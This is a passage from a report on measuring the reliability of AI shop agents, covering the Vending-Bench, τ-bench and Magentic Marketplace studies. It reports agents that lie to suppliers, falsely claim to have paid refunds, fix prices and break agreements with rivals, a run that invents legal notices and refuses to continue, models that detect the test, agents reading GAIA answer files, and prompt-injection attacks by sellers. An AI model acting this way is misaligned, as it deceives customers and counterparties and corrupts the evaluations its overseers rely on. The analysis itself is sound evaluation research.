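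The rule of three assumes that the agent and its surroundings stay the same, but in a shop neither does for long. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that Kalra and Paddock's argument also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

When the owner switches to a new model, the clean record is evidence only about the old one. The new model may well be better, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can also introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm. An owner who changes models every six months never collects 18 clean months on any of them. She would need three shops running at once to check for break-even between updates, and 117 to check for the 5% standard. A run of good updates is only weak evidence that the next one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which an observer who started out ignorant and has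 seen n successes in n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five good updates in a row.

An agent can also change without any update. Many agents keep notes and learn from experience, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that agents that modify themselves have tended to become less safe. In the one screen-based case it covers, the share of unsafe task completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey also reports that experience gained only on harmless tasks made some agents easier to attack on risky ones. A year of harmless transactions could make a shop agent easier to attack in a similar way, although nobody has tested that.

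Customers also learn which stories work on the agent and share them. Suppose this doubles the loss rate every year, starting from one loss every two years. The shop would have a 27% chance of a clean first 18 months, after which the owner would conclude that she is safely past break-even. Her count would be accurate, but it would cover only customers who hadn't yet found the weakness. Six months later, the loss rate would reach two a year and wipe out the profit.

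Other losses surface long after they happen. The owner finds out about a forged invoice within weeks, when the real supplier asks for its money, but a mistake in a tax return may come to light only in an audit. A dismissed employee may sue months afterwards, and a bad clause in a contract may cost nothing until renewal. Actuaries call such losses "incurred but not reported". Suppose these claims take a year on average to appear, with exponentially distributed delays. Then 18 clean months provide as much evidence as about 0.72 years would if losses appeared immediately. That is enough to rule out only rates above about four such losses a year. Ruling out two a year takes about 2.4 clean years. By then the owner may have changed models, so most of her evidence on slow claims will be about agents she no longer uses.

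### Shortening the wait

A hundred shops running in parallel collect 1.5 shop-years in under a week and 58 in seven months. This works if the shops' errors are independent. For an error that would hit all hundred in the same weekend, those seven months count as only seven months of evidence. Running different models helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to do without the independence assumption, but the results are deliberately pessimistic. Running shops in parallel also doesn't make slow claims appear sooner. If claims take a year on average to appear, the 58 shop-years are worth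 only about 14 at the end of the seven months.

**Near misses.** *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that a car company even close to its target will usually see no fatal failures, so the evidence has to come from more frequent, less serious events. These can be tested much sooner. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, one clean month for 100 cars is enough to test the rate of reported crashes. In the shop, a near miss might be a wrong payment that the bank reversed. If one near miss in twenty becomes a $6,000 loss, the owner has to show that there is about one near miss a year at most, which takes just under three years without one, instead of 58 years without a severe loss. If the true ratio is one in five, the same record leaves room for an 18% yearly chance of a severe loss. She can't check the ratio without seeing severe losses,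 and it may change with the model. Trout and colleagues' insurance report found incidents becoming less frequent while the worst ones seemed to grow. If the shop's losses followed that pattern, a near-miss count would mislead her.

**Deliberate stress tests.** The owner can send the agent forged invoices. If it rejects 300 out of 300, the rule of three puts its chance of paying one at no more than 1%. If thieves send five a year, that is at most 0.05 losses a year from forged invoices, about the same bound that 58 clean shop-years would give. But the 300 must resemble what thieves will actually send, and 300 versions of one letter are closer to a single test. She also has to guess the number of attempts, which will rise if thieves find something that works. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that stress testing can measure how reliable software is. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that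 it is safe under normal traffic, but software has no comparable scale of stress, so they regard such tests mainly as a way to find bugs. Stress tests are better at disqualifying an agent, since one that pays 30 of the 300 invoices is unfit whatever its sales record.

Simulation speeds up ordinary trading in a similar way. Butler and Finelli found that testing can establish even extreme reliability when a system receives inputs slowly and testers can run it much faster than real life, as they could with a shop. If a simulator gave the agent one decision every ten seconds, the shop's 36,000 decisions a year would take 100 hours, and 100 copies would finish 58 shop-years in two and a half days. But the simulated customers would have to behave like real ones, and somebody would have to judge whether each decision was right. Butler and Finelli note that judging the answers can take longer than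 running the test, and a bad contract is harder to recognise than a wrong number.

**Evidence from earlier versions.** *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to work out how much an old system's record supports its replacement. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, calculates the worst result consistent with the few beliefs an assessor can defend. Suppose the owner knows that the old model made one severe error in 700,000 decisions, and the new model has completed a month of 3,000 decisions without one. On its own, that month rules out only rates above 36 severe errors a year. If she is also 99% sure that the new model is no worse than the old one, the method gives a worst-case average of about 0.1 a year. If she is only 90% sure, the figure is about 0.5. The result therefore depends mostly on her confidence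 that the new model is no worse, which has to come from evidence other than the clean month, such as running both models on the same cases.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that she would be too optimistic if she applied her beliefs about the old model to the new one and then updated them on its clean record, even if the new model is certainly no worse. Suppose she thought the old model was equally likely to make no severe errors or twenty a year. A clean year from the new model would practically rule out twenty, so she would conclude that it is nearly perfect. But if the old model made twenty, the new one might make two. A model that makes two severe errors a year has a 14% chance of a clean year, so her evidence would not rule that out.

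Carmakers face the same problem with every software release, and statisticians are still working on it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases its cars in stages and extends their use as safe driving accumulates. A shop owner could similarly let a new model pay only small bills at first and raise the limit as its record grows. This would limit the cost of early mistakes, but a record of small payments is weak evidence of how the model would handle a forged $6,000 invoice, because a thief has no reason to send one until the agent can pay it.

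## Simulated businesses and the gap between average and worst runs

Simulation is the cheapest way to collect many years' worth of data on running a shop. Andon Labs launched Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, in early 2025, and average scores have risen steeply since then. The first results also included each model's worst run, which was usually far below its average.

### How Vending-Bench works

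*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent $500 and charges it $2 a day for a vending machine. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about the companies. Goods arrive a few days later. The agent passes physical jobs, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash, to a second agent that stands in for a person on site. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

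The simulation calculates sales with a formula, so customers in this first version don't haggle, complain or ask for free samples. For each product, a language model picks a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales react to price. A drink might have a reference price of $2, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.20, which is 10% above the reference price, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 a day. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise.

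A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, made up of its cash, the money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. The agent sees only the most recent part of its history, so it has tools for keeping notes.

### Averages and minima in 2025

Backlund and Petersson reported the worst of each model's five runs beside the average, as a measure of reliability:

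| Operator | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Lowest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

These models are all long out of date, but their results show how an average can hide large differences between runs. Sonnet's final net worth averaged $2,218, but it grew in only three of five runs. The other two finished with $500 or less, so the three good runs must have averaged at least $3,370. An owner using Sonnet would have ended up with either a business worth several times the starting money or one that barely traded. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged less than half as much as Sonnet but grew the business in four of five runs.

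The human comparison is weak because it rests on a single five-hour run by one person with no prior knowledge of the task. That result is listed as both the human average and the human worst run, while each model had five runs in which to do badly. The player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they repeated the test, and Backlund and Petersson also expect people to vary less than the models did, but nobody ran four more human trials to check this.

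### A run that collapsed

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent ordered stock, and on the morning the delivery was due, it treated the goods as delivered and told the second agent to load the machine. The goods hadn't arrived, so the second agent reported errors. Checking again later in the day would have solved the problem.

The agent had also misread the rules. It thought ten days without sales meant failure, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, and then announced that the business was closing. The $2 fee kept coming out of the account, and because the agent considered the business closed, it reported the fee to the FBI's internet crime centre as automated theft. When an automatic message told it to continue its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead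 and the FBI now held its assets. It answered later reminders with invented legal notices, and the run ended with a blank message.

One of those notices listed $24 as stolen (twelve daily fees) and $476 as still at risk, which matches Sonnet's lowest result in the table. The breakdown cost $24 plus lost sales. In this report's terms, that is a steady loss. Even the lowest result by any model, $157 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, was a loss of only $343, because the agent had only $500 to lose. The early gap between average and worst runs mostly reflects how often agents stopped functioning, rather than forged invoices or ruinous contracts.

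The same mistake about deliveries set off most of the collapses, in both strong and weak models. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice. In a real business such emails could bring a lawsuit or end a supplier relationship, but the simulation does not penalize them. Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents broke down because their memory had filled up, and found almost no relationship across the models between when memory filled up and when sales stopped. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before.

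### A harder test and a single score

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, lengthens the run to a full simulated year. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices, deliver something other than what they promised, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers email to demand refunds. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock no longer adds to the score. The main reported score is the average final balance, usually over five runs.

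Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but within the second version they have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranks the cheaper GPT-6 Sol second, at $14,428 over six runs. A linear fit to the record-setting scores rises by $822 a month.

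Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach that amount.

Andon Labs' leaderboard lists the $11,182 figure as a single-player score, and so does Inc. Russia. Press reports have confused it with results from Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, calls it the average from a year of competitive operation. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400.

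The leaderboard doesn't report the worst run, but it prints a spread beside each average, which limits how bad the worst run can have been. If the spread is the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, the lowest of five runs can be at most four times that figure below the average, and it is that low only if the other four runs are identical. Under the other common readings of the ± sign, the lowest possible run would be closer to the average.

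| Model | Average balance | Spread (±) | Lowest the worst run can have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $11,219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $2,806 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $6,213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | $2,550 |

By the same calculation, every run by every model in the top ten ended with more than $2,100, over four times the starting money. In early 2025, the best model had runs that sold nothing. This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that agents have become much less prone to collapse, even though we don't know the exact result of each model's worst run.

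The floors are no substitute for those minima, though. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245 on average, and its results had nearly twice the spread, so an owner who can afford only one shop might well prefer the older model. Seeing the worst runs would help her more, and Andon Labs already has them. In 2025 Backlund and Petersson wrote that models would have mastered the first test only when they combined high scores with little variation between runs. The leaderboard lets readers switch to a geometric mean, which falls further when a run goes badly. Four runs at $12,000 and one at $500 have an ordinary average of $9,700 and a geometric mean of about $6,400.

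Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, 17% less than Opus 5, although the spread is wide enough that chance may explain some of the drop. Andon Labs subtitled its May 2026 post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Anthropic's Fable models have scored lower still, with Fable 5.1 at $5,422. An owner who used the shortcut from earlier versions, which assumes that a new model is no worse than the last one, would have been wrong several times within a few months.

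### Profit from misconduct

Some of the money in these scores came from behaviour that could get a real firm into trouble. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought from no one else, although it had ordered from competitors, and Claude World reports that this won it a 40% price cut. It also told customers it had paid refunds when it hadn't, and its end-of-year review listed refund avoidance among its successes, with savings of hundreds of dollars. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes similar conduct by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but reports only price fixing by Opus 4.8, and less often than before. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model a step back towards the earlier ones.

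The most common lies are invented price quotes. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and asked for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched the price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. That rule excludes ordinary memory errors, which are frequent, so the tally of lies is probably conservative.

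In the Arena, agents also broke agreements with each other. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals in one game not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked the management to punish it, but the game's management address sent every complaint the same automatic reply and never acted. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 had recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, and later proposed price floors anyway.

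A simulation counts the gains from withheld refunds, price fixing and bluffs about rival quotes as profit. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, so Opus 5 kept about $108 more per game. A real customer can dispute the card payment, complain to a regulator or sue. If withholding that money carried even a 2% chance per game of a $6,000 claim, the expected cost would be $120, which is more than the saving. Opus 5 would also have exchanged a small, predictable expense for a possible tail loss. Price fixing is worse, since it can be a crime in the United States. Bluffing about a rival quote is less serious, because human buyers do it too and rarely end up in court.

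The score is also fixed at the end of the year, so even a simulator with courts and regulators would miss slow claims over refunds, unpaid goods or a cartel unless it kept running for some time after the agent stopped trading. A real business would set money aside for such claims, and a simulator could similarly deduct every refund the agent owed and the value of goods it kept without paying for them. Andon Labs already identifies many of these cases when it reads the logs, but reports them separately from the balance.

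But a high score doesn't require misconduct. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which holds the record, never lied. Sol paid 77 times as much in refunds as Opus 5 and still won their Arena round. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for. A buyer therefore can't assume that a developer's next model will trade as honestly as the last.

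How well these results predict real trading is disputed. The instructions reward only the final balance, and Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, so a model might treat lying as a legitimate move in a game. But Petersson argues that people can usually tell a game from real life and that nobody has shown the same of AI models. The researchers regard the findings as individual observations and doubt that they support a confident ranking of models by reliability. TechFeed points out that when Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported a lower rate of deceptive behaviour than in its other recent models. That report and the Arena results can both be true, since Anthropic used standard audits and the Arena puts an agent under constant pressure to earn.

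### What a simulated year can measure

Simulations work well for comparing agents under the same conditions and for measuring steady losses. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at the same rate all year and buy at good prices. These skills decide whether a shop makes a profit in an ordinary month, and the rising averages are strong evidence that agents are acquiring them.

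Five runs are far too few to rule out rare errors under the rule of three, and cost does not justify stopping there. A simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. If the simulation were faithful, 58 clean years would be enough to meet the 5% standard, at a cost of about $6,000 with Sol or $47,000 with Astra.

Making the simulations realistic is the harder problem. Real thieves profit from finding new tricks and pass on the ones that work, but the simulated suppliers, though they can cheat, gain nothing from a new trick and don't pass successful ones on to the next run. The Arena comes closer because its rival agents profit from fooling one another, but they are as inexperienced as their victims and can't reach the agent's bank account. Simulated customers may demand refunds, but nobody has yet reported one spending hours trying to persuade the agent to sell something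 for far less than it is worth, such as a car for $1.

Vending-Bench 2 also caps the severity of losses, because the agent has no lease, employees, credit line or power to sign a long contract and so can't lose more than its balance. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the instructions warn the agent that payments are irreversible, and that GPT-5.1 prepaid $439 for one order, or 88% of its starting money. If a supplier takes such a payment and closes, the loss is a true tail loss for a business that small. A worst run shows how much of a small cash balance an agent can waste, and an agent with real authority would put far more at risk.

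Models have also begun to recognise the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had recalled the demand formula from the original paper, suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that complaints were exam questions, and sometimes doubted that its trading partners were real. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the test does contain dishonest suppliers and planned disruptions. A model that behaves this way may be more careful in the test than it would be in a real shop, or it may be worse at trading, and we can't tell which from its score.

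Real shops have costs that the simulated vending machine lacks. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when simulated profits were at a record high, Andon Labs' real store and café were both still losing money, partly because of rent and wages.

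## Repeated tests of whether agents act consistently and safely

Testers can check whether an agent makes the same decision each time by giving it one short job, such as a refund request, repeatedly under identical conditions. A simulated year of trading doesn't show this because it ends in a single balance. Handling refunds also resembles the shop's risky decisions more closely than restocking sodas does, because an agent that makes a mistake can pay out money it shouldn't.

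### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test of this kind. The agent gets a company's policy and tools for reading and changing its records, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it was polite. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training more reliable agents, reports that the test has 115 retail tasks, set in a store with 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 50 airline tasks.

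Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts completes eight in a row only 43% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% does so 92% of the time. In 2024 the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of Yao's test tasks, and the models' pass^8 on retail tasks was under 25%.

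Two agents that each succeed in half of all runs can have very different pass^k. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks has a pass^8 of 50%, while one with an even chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.4%. Testers estimate pass^k for a task as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so its estimated pass^3 is 40%. Estimating pass^8 this way takes at least eight runs. For the shop, k is 36,000 decisions a year, and the calculation is the same as for a clean year, except that pass^k counts every failure and the owner worries mainly about the severe ones.

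The length of task an AI agent can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2026, the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length, and extending the curve through those two points would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes. That is a long extrapolation, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and those tasks do not involve running a shop.

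### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants, trains and cars, and found four concerns common to all of these fields. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics for AI agents.

**Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task. For each task, the testers take the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute

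outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Suppose an agent handles four refund requests five times each and gets them right 5, 4, 3 and 0 times. The scores are 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, for an average of 0.60. The paper's February 2026 preprint used a version that overestimated the variation between runs and gave zero to any task with mixed results, so this agent would have scored 0.50. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, explains the mistake and credits four readers with finding it.

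The consistency score also measures how similar the agent's steps and computing use are from run to run. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a shop agent that pays every forged invoice would score 1. The score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

**Robustness** is how much of its performance an agent keeps when conditions change. It is the agent's success rate under the changed conditions divided by its success rate under ordinary conditions, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks as written and 72% when a customer words the same request differently scores 0.9.

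**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent states its confidence from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination reports higher confidence on the tasks it got right than on the ones it got wrong. Discrimination matters most to a shop that relies on its agent to ask for help. An agent that reports 70% for everything may be well calibrated, but its owner can't tell which decisions to check.

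**Safety** is 1 minus the product of the share of runs that break a rule and the average severity of those violations. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in April 2026, broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.60 on a scale where the most serious violation counts as 1. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.962.

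Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three parts. For GPT-5.5 those three parts average 0.89, and including safety would raise the score to 0.90 despite the model's violations. They propose treating any fall in safety as a hard constraint, but don't set a threshold. Even when reported separately, the safety score can be the same for agents with very different risks. An agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

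### How the tests worked

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 came later and aren't included. The models worked on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions for a general assistant that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. People typically answer over 90% of such questions correctly. The second is the airline half of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

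Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the models to always choose the most likely output, which leaves only small technical sources of variation. They warn that this may overestimate the reliability of agents in ordinary use. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. They changed the format of dates and field names in the company's records and made 20% of the agent's tool calls fail.

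That last test is milder than it sounds because the test program retries a failed call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of all calls fail permanently. This may partly explain why most models scored close to the maximum.

To assess safety, GPT-4o checked the log of each run against a list of rules. In the airline tasks, the agent had to verify the customer's identity, get the customer's consent before changing or canceling anything, charge and refund the correct amounts, protect personal data, and follow the policy even if a customer tried to persuade it not to. GPT-4o scored the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, a score of 6 to 8 is high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the formula counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. The published severities are therefore somewhat lower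 than GPT-4o's labels would suggest.

The tests themselves had flaws. While preparing the final version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues discovered that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers. In many other cases, the agent had gone straight to a website that hosted a copy of them. The team blocked these routes before publishing. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that even after revisions, the original contains some tasks that are impossible or lack a single correct answer. A model that fails an impossible task every time looks consistent, and one that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every model, but consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably.

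### What changed in two years

Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The airline results for individual models give a more mixed picture. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the oldest model in the study, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers GPT-5.5's predecessor. The scores fit three runs of each task, 78 per model, and not the five that the paper describes. That makes it possible to work back from the consistency scores to the number of tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed:

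| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Runs completed correctly | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Runs that broke a rule | 50 of 78 | 4 of 78 | 5 of 78 |
| Average severity of a violation | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Safety score | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

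Accuracy almost quadrupled, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five. Overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89, which is a larger improvement than it looks because weak models already score high on this scale. The weakest of the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard completes 17% of its tasks but ranks fifth on outcome consistency because it fails the same tasks every time.

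The fall in violations is the best evidence here for the optimists. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in about 6%, a tenfold improvement in two years. The average severity of a violation fell much less, from 0.70 to 0.60, so most of the gain in safety came from fewer violations. Trout and colleagues' insurance data show a similar pattern, but each new model here committed only four or five violations, so one different grade would noticeably change the average severity.

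The most common violations for all the models were wrong charges and refunds, such as refunding more than the customer paid or applying a credit of the wrong value. Rabanser and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. They are among the easier failures to contain, since an ordinary program can compare a refund with the original payment before issuing it.

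The paper describes severe violations as rare, and most violations as low to moderate in severity. That may be right across all the tests, but GPT-5.5's average of 0.60 on the airline tasks means at least one of its violations received the top grade, because low and medium violations count as only 0.25 and 0.5. One severe violation in 78 runs would be a lot for a business, since a shop that handled ten such requests a month would see about three in two years. Each would probably cost far less than $6,000, because the stakes in these tasks are plane tickets, but the grade doesn't measure cost in dollars.

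The sample is too small to measure rates that low precisely. Five violations in 78 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 14%, so GPT-5.5 may be safer or less safe than GPT-5.2. Even zero violations would show only that a model's rate is probably below 4%, and that limit is too low because three runs of one request are weaker evidence than requests from three different customers. The shop breaks even at one $6,000 error in 600 of its riskier decisions. Ruling out a higher rate would take 1,800 independent trials without an error, 23 times as many as each model had here.

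### Whether capability brings reliability with it

The formula for consistency partly supports the idea that a capable enough agent will also be reliable and that nobody needs to measure reliability separately. If an agent succeeds in a share a of all its runs, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. At 99% accuracy, the score must be at least 0.96. At 80%, the minimum is only 0.36, so two agents with that accuracy can differ widely in consistency.

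Agents that rank higher on the leaderboard for overall reliability also tend to complete more tasks. The six most reliable agents all complete at least 66% of their tasks, while the five least reliable complete 53% or fewer. Newer models are usually both more accurate and more reliable than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues grant the point only for a perfectly accurate agent, and in an appendix they expect models to fall short of that because researchers keep writing harder tests. Their own data provide a better answer. Three agents on the leaderboard complete 79.0%, 79.1% and 80.0% of their tasks. Averaged over the two sets of tasks, they break a rule in about 6%, 3% and 1% of runs, with average severities of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.12. An owner who compared only their accuracy would treat the three as interchangeable, even though the first breaks rules about six times as often as the third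 and its violations are more severe on average.

In the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 60% to 79%, but the number of runs with a violation went from four to five. From these few cases, it seems that the step from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 had already removed nearly all the violations that a better model could easily remove. Littlewood and Strigini observed that frequent faults in software disappear first, which would predict this pattern.

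Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety is welcome in a brainstorming tool, but in a shop the order can matter. An agent that pays an invoice before checking it against the purchase order may pay a wrong one, even though it takes the same two actions as an agent that checks first.

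How an agent's failures are spread across tasks may matter more to an owner than how many there are. GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19 of the 26 airline tasks in all three runs. The expected number would be about 13 if it had the same 79.5% chance of success on every run of every task. Most of its failures came from a handful of tasks, two or three of which it never completed. If the owner knew what kinds of requests these were, she could send them to a person and leave the rest to the agent.

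Agents are not yet much help in identifying their own failures. Discrimination scores measure how often an agent gives a success higher confidence than a failure, and guessing would score 0.5. On the airline tasks, scores improved from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5. But all the agents were severely overconfident on these tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, giving an agent only the tasks it was confident about worked no better than choosing tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Letting an agent work alone and ask a person when in doubt therefore relies on one of the weaker abilities these tests measure.

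The structure of the work also makes a large difference. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. An airline agent has 13 tools and a written policy, so a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible actions. In GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different search. Rewording had little effect on most leading models in the airline tasks but caused pronounced drops in accuracy for several of them on GAIA. In a shop, handling refunds resembles the airline tasks, while finding a supplier or negotiating a lease is more like GAIA. An owner could reasonably hand over the refunds first, particularly since Rabanser and colleagues hold that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy.

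### Counterparties who lie

Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study. The closest they come is a rule against letting a customer talk the agent out of the policy with emotional appeals, false claims of authority or threats to complain. The simulated customers want something ordinary, such as a changed flight, so the violation rate measures the agent's ordinary mistakes.

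*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market from Microsoft, is closer to the owner's problem. Agents acting for consumers look for meals, and agents acting for restaurants try to sell them. Some sellers use manipulation, including psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. The researchers vary the model behind the agents and the amount of competition, and measure how much each tactic distorts the market's outcomes.

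The design separates failures that a shop's accounts would mix together. A buyer that falls for fake credentials needs a way to verify them, while one that obeys instructions hidden in a seller's message has a more basic weakness, since a supplier's email or an invoice could carry such instructions too. Having many sellers could help because an honest alternative is always available, or hurt because there are more chances that one of them is dishonest. The test is limited because a bad purchase costs about as much as a dinner and the researchers chose the tactics in advance.

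If an agent resists 99% of the stories that customers tell it, a thief who tries twenty different stories still has an 18% chance that at least one works. If the agent reacts the same way every time, that story will then work at every shop that uses the same agent, whereas an inconsistent agent might refuse it the next day. But consistency also helps the owner test the agent. A story that works in one test will work again until the agent is corrected, so she can check whether a correction works. With an inconsistent agent, she would have to repeat each story many times to learn whether it ever works.

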